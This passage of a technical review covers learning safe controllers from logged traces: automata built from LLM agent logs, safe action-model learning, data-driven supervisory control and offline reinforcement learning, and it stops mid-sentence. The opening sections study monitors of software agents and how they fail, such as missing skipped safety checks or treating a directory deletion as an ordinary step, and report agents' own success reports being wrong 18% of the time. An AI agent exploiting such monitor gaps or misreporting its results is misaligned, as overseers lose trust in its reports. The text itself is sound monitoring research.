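Software agents based on language models also produce logs, with steps such as searching files, editing code and running tests. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built state machines from twelve public datasets of such logs. They merged all states that follow the same activity into one. Each machine therefore has one state per activity plus a start state, and the twelve machines had between 7 and 43 states.

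For the 100 tank traces, this rule gives four states: the start, after a fill, after a hold and after a drain. Because one hold followed another in four traces, the machine permits any number of holds in a row. It doesn't permit a fill after a hold, because no trace contains that sequence.

Cho and colleagues measure replay fitness, the share of a trace's steps that the machine can follow, averaged over all traces. Fitness on held-out traces was at least 0.997 for every dataset. But a model can score high on fitness by being too permissive. Without forbidden traces, EDSM merged all states into one that accepts any sequence, and it scored 1.000. For this reason, *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) pairs fitness with a precision score, which penalizes a model for permitting behavior that never occurs in the log.

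The machines in the agent study restricted the order of steps, rejecting at least 99.9% of traces with shuffled steps on eight datasets. They were worse at detecting missing steps. On one set of telecom support tasks, they rejected only 61% of traces with a single step deleted, so such a monitor could miss a skipped safety check.

A failed run can also have high fitness, because the logs include failed runs and the machines accept them too. Fitness predicted failure no better than chance. Cho and colleagues predicted it much better with features such as how often a run visited each state and how improbable its steps were. When they compared a failed run with a successful one, these features ranked the failed run as riskier between 70% and 94% of the time, depending on the dataset.

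Their early-warning monitor is less impressive. On SWE-agent, a dataset of coding runs, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.904, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914 because 84% of the runs failed. The monitor typically raised its alarm about a third of the way through a run. The successful runs use only 9 of the machine's 25 states, while the failed runs use all 25. A shield that permits whatever the full log contains would therefore permit much behavior seen only in failed runs.

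### How many traces does it take to see every transition?

Cho and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose the complete machine has r transitions, and each appears in a given trace with a probability of at least p_min. The chance that N independent traces all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − p_min)^N, which is less than e^(−N × p_min). The chance of missing at least one of the r transitions is at most r times as large. Keeping that below an acceptable risk δ requires

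N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p_min

The SWE-agent calculation uses r = 51, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Since ln(51/0.05) is about 6.93, dividing by 0.01 gives 693 traces.

The number of transitions has little effect on how many traces are needed, because it is inside the logarithm. Doubling it adds only about 69 traces. The frequency of the rarest transition matters far more. If that transition appears in one trace in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the requirement rises to about 6,900 traces.

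p_min can't be determined from the log, since the rarest transition may not have occurred yet. In SWE-agent, new rare commands kept appearing until about 1,200 traces. If every transition had a probability of at least 1%, the chance that any was still missing by then would be below 0.1%, so 1% was probably too high for p_min.

The formula's proof also assumes that one occurrence of a transition is enough, but the method keeps most transitions only if they occur at least twice. To remove one-off digressions, Cho and colleagues drop every transition that occurs only once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state. Redoing the calculation for two occurrences raises 693 to about 920.

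This filter could be harmful in a safety application, because a step that occurs only once may be an emergency response. If a 101st tank trace were "fill, hold, emergency drain", the method would drop the last step, and the machine could not reach the emergency drain. Replay fitness on the log would fall only from 1 to 0.997.

Even with the right p_min, the formula covers only transitions that the logging policy would produce sooner or later.

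### Why a high score can hide a rare branch

Replay fitness counts steps, so common steps dominate it. In SWE-agent, 1,730 of the 2,000 traces are distinct, but they consist mostly of the same few dozen pairs of consecutive activities, so the machine can follow nearly all of a new trace. Fitness reached 0.99 after 240 traces, long before the last rare commands appeared.

Grouping commands into symbols can also hide rare behavior. Cho and colleagues grouped 175 different commands in SWE-agent into seven categories. If a category such as "execute" covered both running a test and deleting a directory, replay would treat both as the same step.

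Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they haven't found. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues, 2025) applies the ecologists' formulas to event logs, where each pair of consecutive activities can count as a species. Suppose a log of 10,000 such pairs contains 48 kinds, of which six occur once and two occur twice. The estimated number of unseen kinds is the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice, or 6²/(2 × 2) = 9. The log would then contain about 84% of all kinds (48 out of 57), but only about 6 in 10,000 future pairs would be new, so a model could lack nine branches and still score above 0.999.

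The estimate of nine is a lower bound that depends on how many kinds occur exactly once, so an engineer should count those kinds before a filter removes them.

A rare branch becomes more important if the new controller reaches it more often than the old one did. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows this with a board game whose rules a language model writes as code. One rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A version of the code without that rule passed a test on random games with 100% accuracy. When a planner used this version to choose moves, it was right about at least 98% of the states that came up, but the planner scored 40% against an opponent with the correct rules, where an even match would give about 50%. A test on N random games misses such a rule with probability (1 − 0.025)^N, which is about 60%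 for 20 games.

More examples didn't repair that model, although the language model encoded the rule correctly when the instructions included it. The large gain from one extra trace in *Trace2ST* may therefore not carry over to other tasks. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) also found errors that tests missed. When a small language model wrote their simulators, every program passed the automatic checks, but none was correct on every branch.

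### Learning required steps from a few runs

*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) describes a method for learning from a log what a correct run must contain. The method needs only 2 to 10 successful runs. It merges them into one graph and keeps the states that every path to the end passes through. In the tank's traces, filling and draining are required, and holding is optional.

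A new run passes if it contains the required steps in order and ends in the right state, whatever else it does. "Fill, hold, fill, drain" would pass, even though the second fill happens when the tank is already high. The method can check whether a run completed its task, but it doesn't restrict untried actions.

With only three training runs, the method can also mistake an optional step for a required one. A step that occurs in 90% of correct runs has a 73% chance of appearing in all three. When it does, the method will reject correct runs that skip the step.

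Sharma and colleagues tested their method on an AI agent operating a code editor, using three runs for training and 25 for testing, of which 14 had failed. The method classified all 25 correctly, while the agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82% of the time. The result is promising, but the product failures all had the same artificial cause, a missing extension. The method also ignores timing, so a run in which a tank drains two hours late would still pass.

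## What can a log guarantee without further trials?

An engineer can permit only actions that work in every model that fits the log. The reconstructed PLC programs and the learned state machines instead rely on guesses about what happens beyond the recording. If the log is accurate and the chosen class of models includes the real system, the permitted actions also work there, so nobody has to estimate which model is most likely.

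Researchers in AI planning use this idea to work out what each action requires and changes. Control theorists use it for plants in which the controller cannot prevent some events.

### Preconditions and effects

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It needs an action model, which lists each action's preconditions (what must be true before the action) and effects (what the action makes true). Stern and Juba build this model from traces of successful plans. They describe a state with variables that each have a few possible values, and a precondition requires one variable to have a particular value. They assume that the log records every variable, an action always has the same effects, and only actions change the state.

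Take an action a that occurs several times in the log, and let s and s′ be the states just before and just after each occurrence. The real preconditions pre(a) and effects eff(a) must lie within these bounds:

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

The set ⋂ s contains the facts that were true before every occurrence. If a fact was false before any successful occurrence, the action evidently doesn't need it, so every real precondition is in ⋂ s. Some facts may be in ⋂ s by coincidence, and the action might have no preconditions, so the lower bound is the empty set. The set s′ \ s contains the facts that became true during the action, and these must be effects. A fact that was false after any occurrence can't be an effect.

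The safe model uses the upper bound for the preconditions and the lower bound for the effects. It leaves out actions that never occur in the log.

To prove that this model is sound, suppose it permits action a in some state. All the facts in ⋂ s are then true, including the real preconditions, so the action will work. The model must also predict the right value for each variable. Any effect the model lists is real. If a has no effect on a variable in the model or in reality, the value stays the same in both. The remaining case is a real effect that the model lacks, such as setting a valve to open. The model can lack this effect only if the valve was already open before every logged occurrence of a, since otherwise the log would show the valve changing. "Valve open" is then one of the learned preconditions, so the valve is already open and stays open in both the model and reality. Each step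 therefore ends in the predicted state, and the whole plan works.

Here, "safe" means only that a plan will run and lead to the states the model predicts. Those states may still be harmful. If a log contained a fill at high that flooded the room, the model would permit the same fill again and correctly predict a flood, so someone would still have to instruct the planner to avoid floods.

### A truck and a package

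Stern and Juba's example has one truck, one package and three locations, A, B and C. In the first trace, the truck starts at A, drives to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads it. This trace alone gives the following model:

| Action | Learned preconditions | Learned effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from A to B | truck at A, package at B | truck at B |
| Pick up at B | truck at B, package at B | package on truck |
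| Drive from B to C | truck at B, package on truck | truck at C |
| Unload at C | truck at C, package on truck | package at C |

The preconditions for driving are too strict, because a truck can leave A wherever the package is. Suppose a second trace shows the truck driving from A to B to C while the package stays at A. The package's position then differs between the two occurrences of each drive, so it is removed from the preconditions, and only the truck's position remains.

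With these two traces, the planner can fetch a package from B and deliver it to C. It can't bring the truck back or fetch a package from A, because the log contains neither action.

After one trace in which the truck leaves A while the package is at B, the learned model lets the truck leave A only when the package is at B. This rule may be stricter than the real one, but a system that had it would have produced the same trace. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* proves that any model permitting more would be unsafe in at least one system that fits the log. Gold's result about positive examples doesn't rule out this guarantee, because the method only has to permit actions that the real model permits, not identify that model.

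### How many traces does the planner need?

More traces don't make the plans any safer, since under the assumptions every plan already works. They let the planner solve more problems. Stern and Juba prove that the following number of traces is enough:

m ≥ (2 ln d)|A|/ε × (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of state variables, and d is the largest number of values any variable can have. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner will then solve at least a fraction 1 − ε of new solvable problems drawn from the same distribution as the problems in the log.

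The truck example has two variables. The package has four possible positions, including on the truck, so d = 4. The 12 actions are six drives, three pickups and three unloadings. With ε = δ = 0.05, the first factor is about 665 and the second about 10.9, which gives roughly 7,260 traces.

The proof resembles Cho and colleagues' calculation for missing transitions. If a set of preconditions would block at least a fraction ε/2 of new traces, the probability that it allows all m logged traces is at most (1 − ε/2)^m. There are at most d^(|X||A|) such sets, and m has to be large enough to make it unlikely that any of them allows every logged trace. The logarithm in the formula mainly ensures that the log contains every action that new problems often need.

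The bound applies only to tasks from the same distribution as those in the log. If nobody has ever emptied the tank for cleaning, the bound does not guarantee that the planner will be able to do it.

A failure to find a plan is also weak evidence that none exists. Suppose 90% of problems have a solution and the planner solves 95% of those. It then finds no plan for 14.5% of all problems, made up of the 10% that have no solution and another 4.5% that do. So when the planner finds nothing, there is a 31% chance that a solution exists.

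Aineto and Scala's complete model, which rules out only what recorded failures disprove, can settle some of these cases. Every plan that works in reality also exists in the complete model, so if that model has no plan for a problem, the problem is unsolvable. Failed attempts make this model more useful. Suppose an attempt to pick up the package at B failed while the truck was still at A. The first trace left two possible preconditions for this action, "truck at B" and "package at B". Only "truck at B" was false during the failed attempt, so it must be a real precondition. If both had been false, the log would show only that at least one of them is real.

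### The same log in two notations

The guarantee depends on how engineers describe the state. Suppose the log shows "open drain" once when the level was normal and once when it was high, but never when it was low. If a single variable holds the level, its two logged values differ, so the learned preconditions omit it and the model permits opening the drain when the level is low.

Now suppose the engineers describe the same log with yes/no facts:

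| | Low? | Normal? | High? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first opening | no | yes | no |
| Before the second opening | no | no | yes |
| True both times | not low | nothing | nothing |

"Not low" was true both times, so it stays in the preconditions, and the model blocks the drain at low.

Stern and Juba's 2017 method uses variables with several values, while *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* uses yes/no facts and their negations. Both proofs are correct. With a single level variable, a precondition can only require one particular level, and two successful openings at different levels rule out every such precondition. If the real requirement is "any level except low", this notation can't express it, so the real system is not among the models the method considers and the theorem doesn't apply. The software will still produce plans, and nothing in the log will show that the theorem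 doesn't apply.

Yes/no facts fix this case, but a precondition is still a list of facts that must all be true. Suppose the operators of another tank sometimes fill it at normal with the drain shut, and sometimes at high with the drain open, which is harmless because the water runs out. The only fact these fills share is that the level isn't low, so the learned precondition is "not low". The model then permits a fill at high with the drain shut, which floods the room. The real requirement is "not high, or drain open", and a list of facts that must all be true can't express the "or".

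An engineer who suspects this could add a fact, "high with the drain shut". That fact was false before every logged fill, so its negation would become a precondition and block the dangerous fill. But adding a fact for every combination would make the model much stricter, and the planner would need many more traces. A safe action model therefore permits state-action pairs beyond those in the log, and these are safe only if the real preconditions have the assumed form.

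The assumption that actions have fixed effects can also fail. No model with fixed effects fits the original tank's log, because only one of the holds at high led to an overflow. Without that run, such a model would fit the log and wrongly guarantee that holding at high never causes an overflow. *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) and *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) extend the approach to actions with random effects, where the guarantees become statistical.

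### One rule for many objects

Stern and Juba's method can't use a drive from A to B to learn about driving from B to C. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* instead learns a single action, "drive", with blanks for the truck, the origin and the destination. With this method, one trace with two drives is enough to learn the real rule for driving between any two locations.

This greatly reduces the number of traces needed. For the truck example, again with ε = δ = 0.05, the paper calculates that 324 are enough, or 412 if the package's location is included. Neither number grows as locations are added, while Stern and Juba's bound rises from about 7,260 traces for three locations to about 149,000 for ten. In experiments on twelve domains from a planning competition, the method learned the real action model from at most two traces. These domains are artificial and fit the method's assumptions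 well, so a log from a real plant may be much less informative.

Each blank in an action must refer to a different object. Suppose an action takes two valves, but in the log it was only used with the same valve in both places. If that valve ends up open, we can't tell from the log whether the action opens the first valve, the second or both. An extended version of the method handles this by permitting the action only where all three possibilities would have the same result, for instance because both valves are already open.

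Lifting also assumes that objects of the same type behave alike. If engineers give the tanks in Plants A and B the same type and don't record which one has the cut-off valve, the model will permit a fill at high in Plant B because the same fill was harmless in Plant A.

### Numeric readings

Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues extend the method to numbers in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023). They assume that an action's numeric preconditions are linear inequalities that must all hold, and that its effects follow linear formulas. Under these assumptions, an action that works in two states also works in every state on the straight line between them, as long as the yes/no preconditions hold.

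The N-SAM algorithm therefore permits an action only inside the convex hull of the recorded states, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. If a tank's logged fills range from 20% to 70%, N-SAM permits any fill in that range but none above 70%. This is much more cautious than SAI's rule, which can permit everything up to the lowest failed fill. But N-SAM still relies on the real condition having no gaps. If a pump was logged running well at 1,000 and 3,000 revolutions per minute, N-SAM would permit 2,000, even though the pump might shake itself apart at that speed.

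N-SAM drops an action with n numeric variables unless it has at least n + 1 recorded states that don't all lie on the same line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. Mordoch and colleagues illustrate this with an action that moves workers between farms. The action involves three numeric variables, and the log contains three states, all with an empty destination farm. N-SAM needs four, so it forbids the action everywhere. An improved version, N-SAM*, works within the plane that contains the three states. It permits the move only to an empty farm and only within the triangle formed by those states. The real action requires only a worker at the first farm and a border shared by the two farms.

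Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe method could permit more than N-SAM* does with the same traces. In their experiments, N-SAM* performed as well as N-SAM overall and significantly better in two domains. The guarantee assumes that the calculations have no rounding errors, and the time to compute the hull grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their software could handle only eight dimensions, so in two domains they had to specify which quantities were relevant.

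Mordoch and colleagues also show that N-SAM can't have a general bound like Stern and Juba's. Even when the real precondition is a single inequality between two variables, such as x ≤ y, no safe method is guaranteed to solve most problems after a fixed number of traces. Suppose all the recorded states lie on a circle. Every other point on the circle is outside their convex hull, however many states the log contains, so a straight line can separate it from them. That line might be the boundary of the real precondition, so a safe method has to forbid the action at every point on the circle that isn't in the log. They note that the broadest conditions known to avoid this problem are separate limits on each variable, such as a level between 20% and 70% and a temperature below 80°C.

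### Effects that depend on the situation

Some actions have an effect only under certain conditions. In *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024) give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. A log of hundreds of successful treatments may include no such patient.

The algorithm keeps a list of all the conditions that could still trigger each effect. Suppose filling a tank set off an alarm, and the log leaves two possible causes, a high level and a high inlet pressure. Filling the tank again will set off the alarm if both are present and won't if neither is. The model permits filling in these two cases, and also when the alarm is already on, because the outcome is certain. It forbids filling when the alarm is off and only one of the two conditions is present.

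The method needs complete and noise-free traces, and each effect may have only one triggering condition. An engineer also has to specify n, the maximum number of facts in a condition, and the bound on how many traces are needed rises steeply with n. For 10 yes/no facts and five actions, with ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 77,000 traces if n = 1, about one million if n = 2, and over eight million if n = 3. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe method can avoid this exponential growth. In experiments, a few traces were often enough, and the learned models solved most of the test problems in most domains, but all the domains tested met the method's assumptions.

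### Missing readings and missing variables

All these methods assume that the log records every variable at every step. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) relaxes this assumption with two algorithms that remain safe when some readings are missing. One draws conclusions about a fact only when the log records it immediately before and after the action. Missing readings therefore keep possible preconditions in the model for longer, so the planner solves fewer problems, but its plans still work. In the paper's experiments, the algorithms often outperformed FAMA, an established method without a safety guarantee.

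A missing variable is more serious than a missing reading. If the log never records the inlet pump, the algorithm cannot keep "pump off" as a precondition for holding at high.

In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions and States*, Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) present an algorithm that also infers facts missing from the log. From the actions of an agent that moves around a grid and carries packages, it can infer that the agent has a position and holds at most one package at a time, although the log records neither. They prove that the learned model is equivalent to the real one if the traces are rich enough. A user can't tell from the log alone whether they are, whereas Stern and Juba's guarantee holds for any number of traces.

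### Events the controller can't prevent

Safe action models assume that nothing changes unless the controller acts, which is false in many plants. A leaking inlet can raise the water level during a hold, and a machine can break down at any time. Control theorists call an event controllable if the controller can block it and uncontrollable if it can't.

In *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai (2026) study how to control such a plant without a model of it. Their controller is a supervisor, which observes the events so far and decides which controllable events to disable next. It can't disable uncontrollable events or force any event to happen.

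The supervisor's designer has two kinds of data. The observed behaviour, D, consists of recorded event sequences, with those that reached a goal marked. The known-impossible behaviour, D⁻, consists of sequences that prior knowledge rules out. For example, an engineer knows, without seeing a machine's internal design, that it can't produce anything before someone turns it on. A sequence doesn't belong in D⁻ just because it is missing from the log.

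The designer also has a specification that says which sequences are acceptable. Let K be the set of recorded sequences that reached a goal and are acceptable, and let K̄ contain every beginning of a sequence in K, including the empty one and the complete ones. A supervisor that permits exactly K, and works in every plant consistent with the data, exists if and only if K isn't empty and

sσ ∈ K̄ ∪ D⁻ for every s in K̄ and every uncontrollable event σ.

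Liu and colleagues call data informative if, at every point along an acceptable route, each uncontrollable event either continues an acceptable route or is known to be impossible. This criterion is necessary because, if it is violated, either the log shows that an uncontrollable event can happen and lead off the acceptable routes, or the log contains no information about the event. In the second case, a plant where the event happens fits the data as well as one where it doesn't, and the supervisor can't stop the event.

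### A robot that drifts

Liu and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a robot that must reach a goal without entering a danger zone. The robot has five controllable moves, a, b, c, e and f. The uncontrollable event d is a drift caused by a disturbance.

The first log contains two routes to the goal, a-d-f and b-c-f, and one route, a-e, that ended elsewhere. The second log contains two routes to the goal, a-c-b and b-c-f, and one run, a-c-d, in which the robot drifted into the danger zone. Each log has its own list of impossible sequences. The table shows what is known from the data about a drift at each point along the acceptable routes.

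| Moves so far | Drift next, first log | Drift next, second log |
|---|---|---|
| none | impossible | impossible |
| a | continues an acceptable route | unknown |
| b | impossible | impossible |
| a, d | impossible | not on a route |
| a, c | not on a route | recorded, leads to danger |
| b, c | impossible | impossible |
| complete route | impossible | impossible |

The first log meets the criterion, so Liu and colleagues can construct a supervisor that works in every plant consistent with that log. The second log fails the criterion in two places. The robot is known to drift into danger after a-c, and nobody knows whether it can drift after a alone or where it would end up.

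Prior knowledge settles six of the seven checks for the first log, and the log itself settles only one. After *a*, the resulting supervisor disables every controllable move, because the only acceptable route continues with a drift. The robot then has to wait for this disturbance, which may never come. The theorem guarantees only that the goal stays reachable, so the robot may never get there.

### Giving up some routes

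If the data fail the criterion, the designer can shrink the specification. For the second log, removing a-c-b leaves only b-c-f. The data rule out a drift at the start, after b, after b-c and at the goal, so the smaller specification passes. The new supervisor never lets the robot begin with a.

Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the largest part of the specification for which a supervisor exists. It arranges the recorded and impossible sequences in a prefix tree and removes every state that violates the criterion. It then removes states from which the robot can no longer reach a goal. If an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state, the algorithm also removes the state before it, and repeats this until only controllable events, which the supervisor can disable, lead to removed states.

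In the paper's example, the acceptable routes are a-b, a-c-f and a-e-d, and d is again uncontrollable. The algorithm removes a-b because the data don't show whether d can follow it. It removes a-c-f because the data show that d can follow it, and the resulting route is not acceptable. The state after a-c is now a dead end, so the algorithm removes it too. Only a-e-d remains, so the supervisor disables b and c after a.

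Removing routes from a specification by hand can make it fail. Suppose a-b and a-b-d are both acceptable, and the data meet the criterion. If a designer drops a-b-d because the shorter route seems more cautious, the remaining specification fails, since the supervisor can't prevent d after a-b.

Sometimes nothing remains, and the designer then needs more prior knowledge or more data. New data don't always help, because each additional acceptable route adds points at which every uncontrollable event needs an explanation. Liu and colleagues therefore stress that the observations and the prior knowledge have to match, which matters more than the amount of either.

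### Why the log is never enough by itself

By the criterion, a finite log without prior knowledge cannot pass if the plant has any uncontrollable event. Adding such an event to the end of the longest acceptable sequence in the log gives a sequence longer than any in K̄, so the new sequence can pass only if it is in D⁻.

The tank shows how demanding this is. Suppose overflow is an uncontrollable event, and the acceptable sequences are "fill, drain", "fill, hold, drain" and "fill, hold, hold, drain". If the recorded overflow came right after the first hold, the supervisor has to forbid holding at high, which leaves only "fill, drain". The log contains 100 fills at normal with no overflow immediately after any of them. Unless engineers can establish that such an overflow is impossible, for instance because the pump can't deliver enough water in one fill, the supervisor still has to forbid filling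 too, which keeps the tank safe but unused. Even a million fills without an overflow wouldn't change this, because the criterion depends on whether an overflow is possible, however unlikely it is.

A controller can refuse to take an action it has never tried, but it can't stop the plant from producing an event that hasn't yet occurred. Restricting a controller to logged actions therefore guarantees safety only if somebody also knows which events the plant can't produce on its own. Stern and Juba's method needs this knowledge too. It assumes that nothing changes except through actions, which amounts to putting every uncontrollable event in D⁻. That assumption may be reasonable for a warehouse with reliable sensors and no other traffic, but it's false for a tank with a leaking inlet.

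Liu and colleagues tested their approach on small examples and on the exploration of an unknown environment, and found that more complicated plants need better prior knowledge. Their supervisor can only disable events, so it has less power than many real controllers. A real controller might be able to open the drain quickly enough to prevent an overflow, so it wouldn't need proof that the overflow is impossible. Liu and colleagues leave such forced actions for future work.

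## How does offline reinforcement learning avoid untried actions?

The supervisor in Liu and colleagues' work had to forbid filling the tank at all unless engineers could rule out an overflow. Offline reinforcement learning allows more risk because the result might improve on the old controller. It estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and chooses the action with the highest estimate, but the estimate is a guess for any action missing from the log.

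### How one wrong guess spreads

Most of these methods start from Q-learning. For every state s and action a, Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the total future reward after taking a in s. Each logged step contains a state, an action, a reward r and the next state s′, and the algorithm uses it to update one estimate:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′,a′)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The maximum runs over every action a′ available in the next state, including actions never tried there.

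Suppose each decision in the tank again earns −1 if an overflow or a flood follows and 0 otherwise, so no true value can be above 0. Let γ be 0.9, and let each fill raise the level by one step and each drain lower it by one. A neural network happens to guess 5 for filling at high. The log contains no such fill, so no update corrects the guess, but it does affect the other estimates:

| Pair | Estimate | Where it comes from |
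|---|---|---|
| Fill at high | 5 | the network's guess |
| Fill at normal | 4.5 | 0.9 × 5 |
| Drain at high | 4.05 | 0.9 × 4.5 |
| Fill at low | 4.05 | 0.9 × 4.5 |

The new controller fills at every level. When it starts at the low level in Plant B, its third decision floods the room. The estimates for the last three pairs are still wrong, even though each pair has at least 100 records in the log.

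A learner that could experiment would fill the high tank once, receive −1 and lower its estimate. An offline learner never gets that correction, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated running robot on an expert's data. Its estimated values were very large and positive while its actual scores were negative, and adding samples didn't close the gap.

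A lookup table has the same problem as a network, because a state-action pair missing from the log keeps its initial value. In the tank, an initial value of zero equals the score of a controller that never has an accident, so it isn't a neutral starting point.

### The experiments that exposed the problem

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how serious this error is in practice. They used a simulated one-legged hopping robot and DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions. One agent controlled the robot and produced the data, and a second agent learned from the data without ever acting. They compared the two in three settings:

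- The second agent learned from everything the first had recorded over a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety.
- Both agents learned at the same time from identical data, but only the first chose the actions.
- The second agent learned from a million steps by a fully trained expert.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three cases. Most strikingly, even with identical data, the same algorithm failed in every trial when it couldn't test its own choices. With the expert's data, the second agent soon switched to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew without limit.

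In the eight years since these experiments, researchers have developed three main remedies. One restricts which actions the policy may choose, another lowers the value estimates for unlogged actions, and the third avoids evaluating those actions during training.

### Choosing only among logged actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). In its simplest form, it changes only the maximum in the update:

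Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) over actions a′ logged in s′]

When the tank is high, the maximum now covers only holding and draining. This is a hard ban on filling, so its guessed value of 5 has no effect, and a larger guess wouldn't either. Draining ends up with a value of about 0 and holding with about −0.05, because one hold in 20 led to an overflow. The new controller therefore always drains a high tank.

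In a deterministic plant with a log of complete traces, this method provably finds the best policy that uses only logged state-action pairs. That policy is at least as good as the old controller from any logged state. But the tank isn't deterministic, and the method allows an action in a state after a single record of it. If the log contained only one instance of holding at high, and it went well, BCQ would assign holding as high a value as draining.

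For larger problems, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, train a network to estimate how often the old controller chose each action. BCQ then permits an action only if its estimated probability is more than a chosen fraction (0.3 in the paper) of the most common action's probability in the same state.

In the tank, that would leave one action per level. At the high level, the old controller held 20 times and drained 100 times, a ratio of 0.2, so BCQ bans holding there. It also bans holding at low (0.25), and filling and draining at normal (0.26 each). The learned values then have no effect on the choice, and the new controller always takes the old one's most common action at each level. The results on nine Atari games were similar. BCQ beat every other method tested in all nine, but in most games it only matched the agent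 that had produced the data, once that agent's random moves were removed.

A threshold of 0.1 would restore all seven logged pairs, but the ban on filling at the high level would then depend more heavily on the network's estimates. That action never occurs in the log, but the network gives every action some probability, and it may overestimate this one because fills are common at the neighbouring level. If it gave filling a probability of 9% and draining 75%, the ratio would be 0.12, which is above the threshold, and the ban would fail. At a threshold of 0, BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning.

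### Matching frequencies or staying within the set

A policy can stay close to the data by matching how often the old controller took each action, or merely by avoiding actions it never took. Kumar and colleagues argue that requiring matching frequencies is too strict. When the tank was at high, the old controller held 17% of the time. A policy that did the same would overflow the tank after about 0.8% of its decisions at high. If the policy only has to choose among actions the old controller took, it can drain every time.

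Researchers call this set the support of the logging policy. With π_b for the logging policy and ε for a small cut-off, the rule is

π(a|s) = 0 whenever π_b(a|s) < ε

In the tank example, a cut-off of ε = 0.1 keeps all seven logged pairs. Raising it to ε = 0.18 removes holding when the level is high, which is good, but also removes filling and draining when it is normal, which the plant may need. A higher cut-off reduces extrapolation error but is more likely to exclude the best action.

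The rule is a hard ban in theory, but their algorithm, BEAR, enforces it only approximately. BEAR draws a few actions from the new policy and a few from the log, and measures the distance between the two samples with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. The average distance over the logged states must stay below 0.05. Kumar and colleagues describe the statistic as only "roughly suited" to checking support. Using an average also weakens safety, because a policy could stray far from the log in a rare state if it stays close in common ones, and only 12% of the tank's decisions are at high.

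In tests on simulated robots, BEAR beat BCQ when the data came from a half-trained agent. When the data came from random actions, BCQ mostly copied those actions, while a standard method with no restriction often did well. Random data contain every kind of action, so the standard method's success is good evidence that missing actions cause the failures.

### Lowering the value of unlogged actions

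Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available but lowers the estimates of those outside the data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training error. With c for the weight of the penalty, a common version minimises the following quantity, averaged over the log:

c × [log Σ exp Q(s,a) − mean Q(s,a) over logged actions] + ½ × (Q-learning error)²

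The sum covers all actions, and its logarithm behaves like a smooth maximum, so the first term mainly pushes down the highest estimates. The second term pushes the estimates for logged actions back up, and the last term keeps those estimates consistent with the recorded rewards. Levine and colleagues describe logged actions as "anchored" by this last term.

If the estimates at high are 5 for filling and 0 for the other two actions, about 99% of the downward push falls on filling, and no record raises its estimate again. Filling's share of the push shrinks as its estimate falls, to only 0.3% at −5. In a neural network, the estimate for filling at high shares parameters with the estimate for filling at normal, so it may not fall far enough.

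CQL's theory shows what the penalty amounts to. The policy maximises its estimated reward minus c times this quantity in each state it visits:

Σ π(a|s) × [π(a|s) / π_b(a|s) − 1]

In the high state, the quantity is 0.2 for a policy that always drains and 5 for one that always holds. Computing it for a policy that always fills requires dividing by zero. The theory avoids this by assuming the log contains every action in every logged state, but the tank's log does not.

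If operators ever took an action in a given state, the penalty for it there is finite, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose operators had filled the tank in 1% of their decisions at high, without a flood so far, and the engineer sets c to 0.01. The penalty for always filling at high is then 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 per decision. If the plant earns a production bonus of 3 for every fill, the new controller will fill the high tank despite the penalty.

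The penalty also applies to rare logged actions, so CQL is closer to matching the frequencies of logged actions than to staying within the support. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the quantity above as the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of frequencies differ. In the paper's experiments on mixtures of expert and random data, CQL's scores fell as the share of random data grew.

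CQL gives the engineer a cautious estimate of the policy's value. If the assumptions hold and c is large enough, the true value is at least as high as the estimate. This guarantee applies to the average over the actions the policy takes, so the estimate for a single common action may still be too high. CQL also sets no separate limit on accidents, so a high enough production bonus could outweigh an occasional flood.

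### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an unlogged action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with a separate estimate V(s) of how good a state is, based only on the actions logged there. They alternate between minimising two errors over the log:

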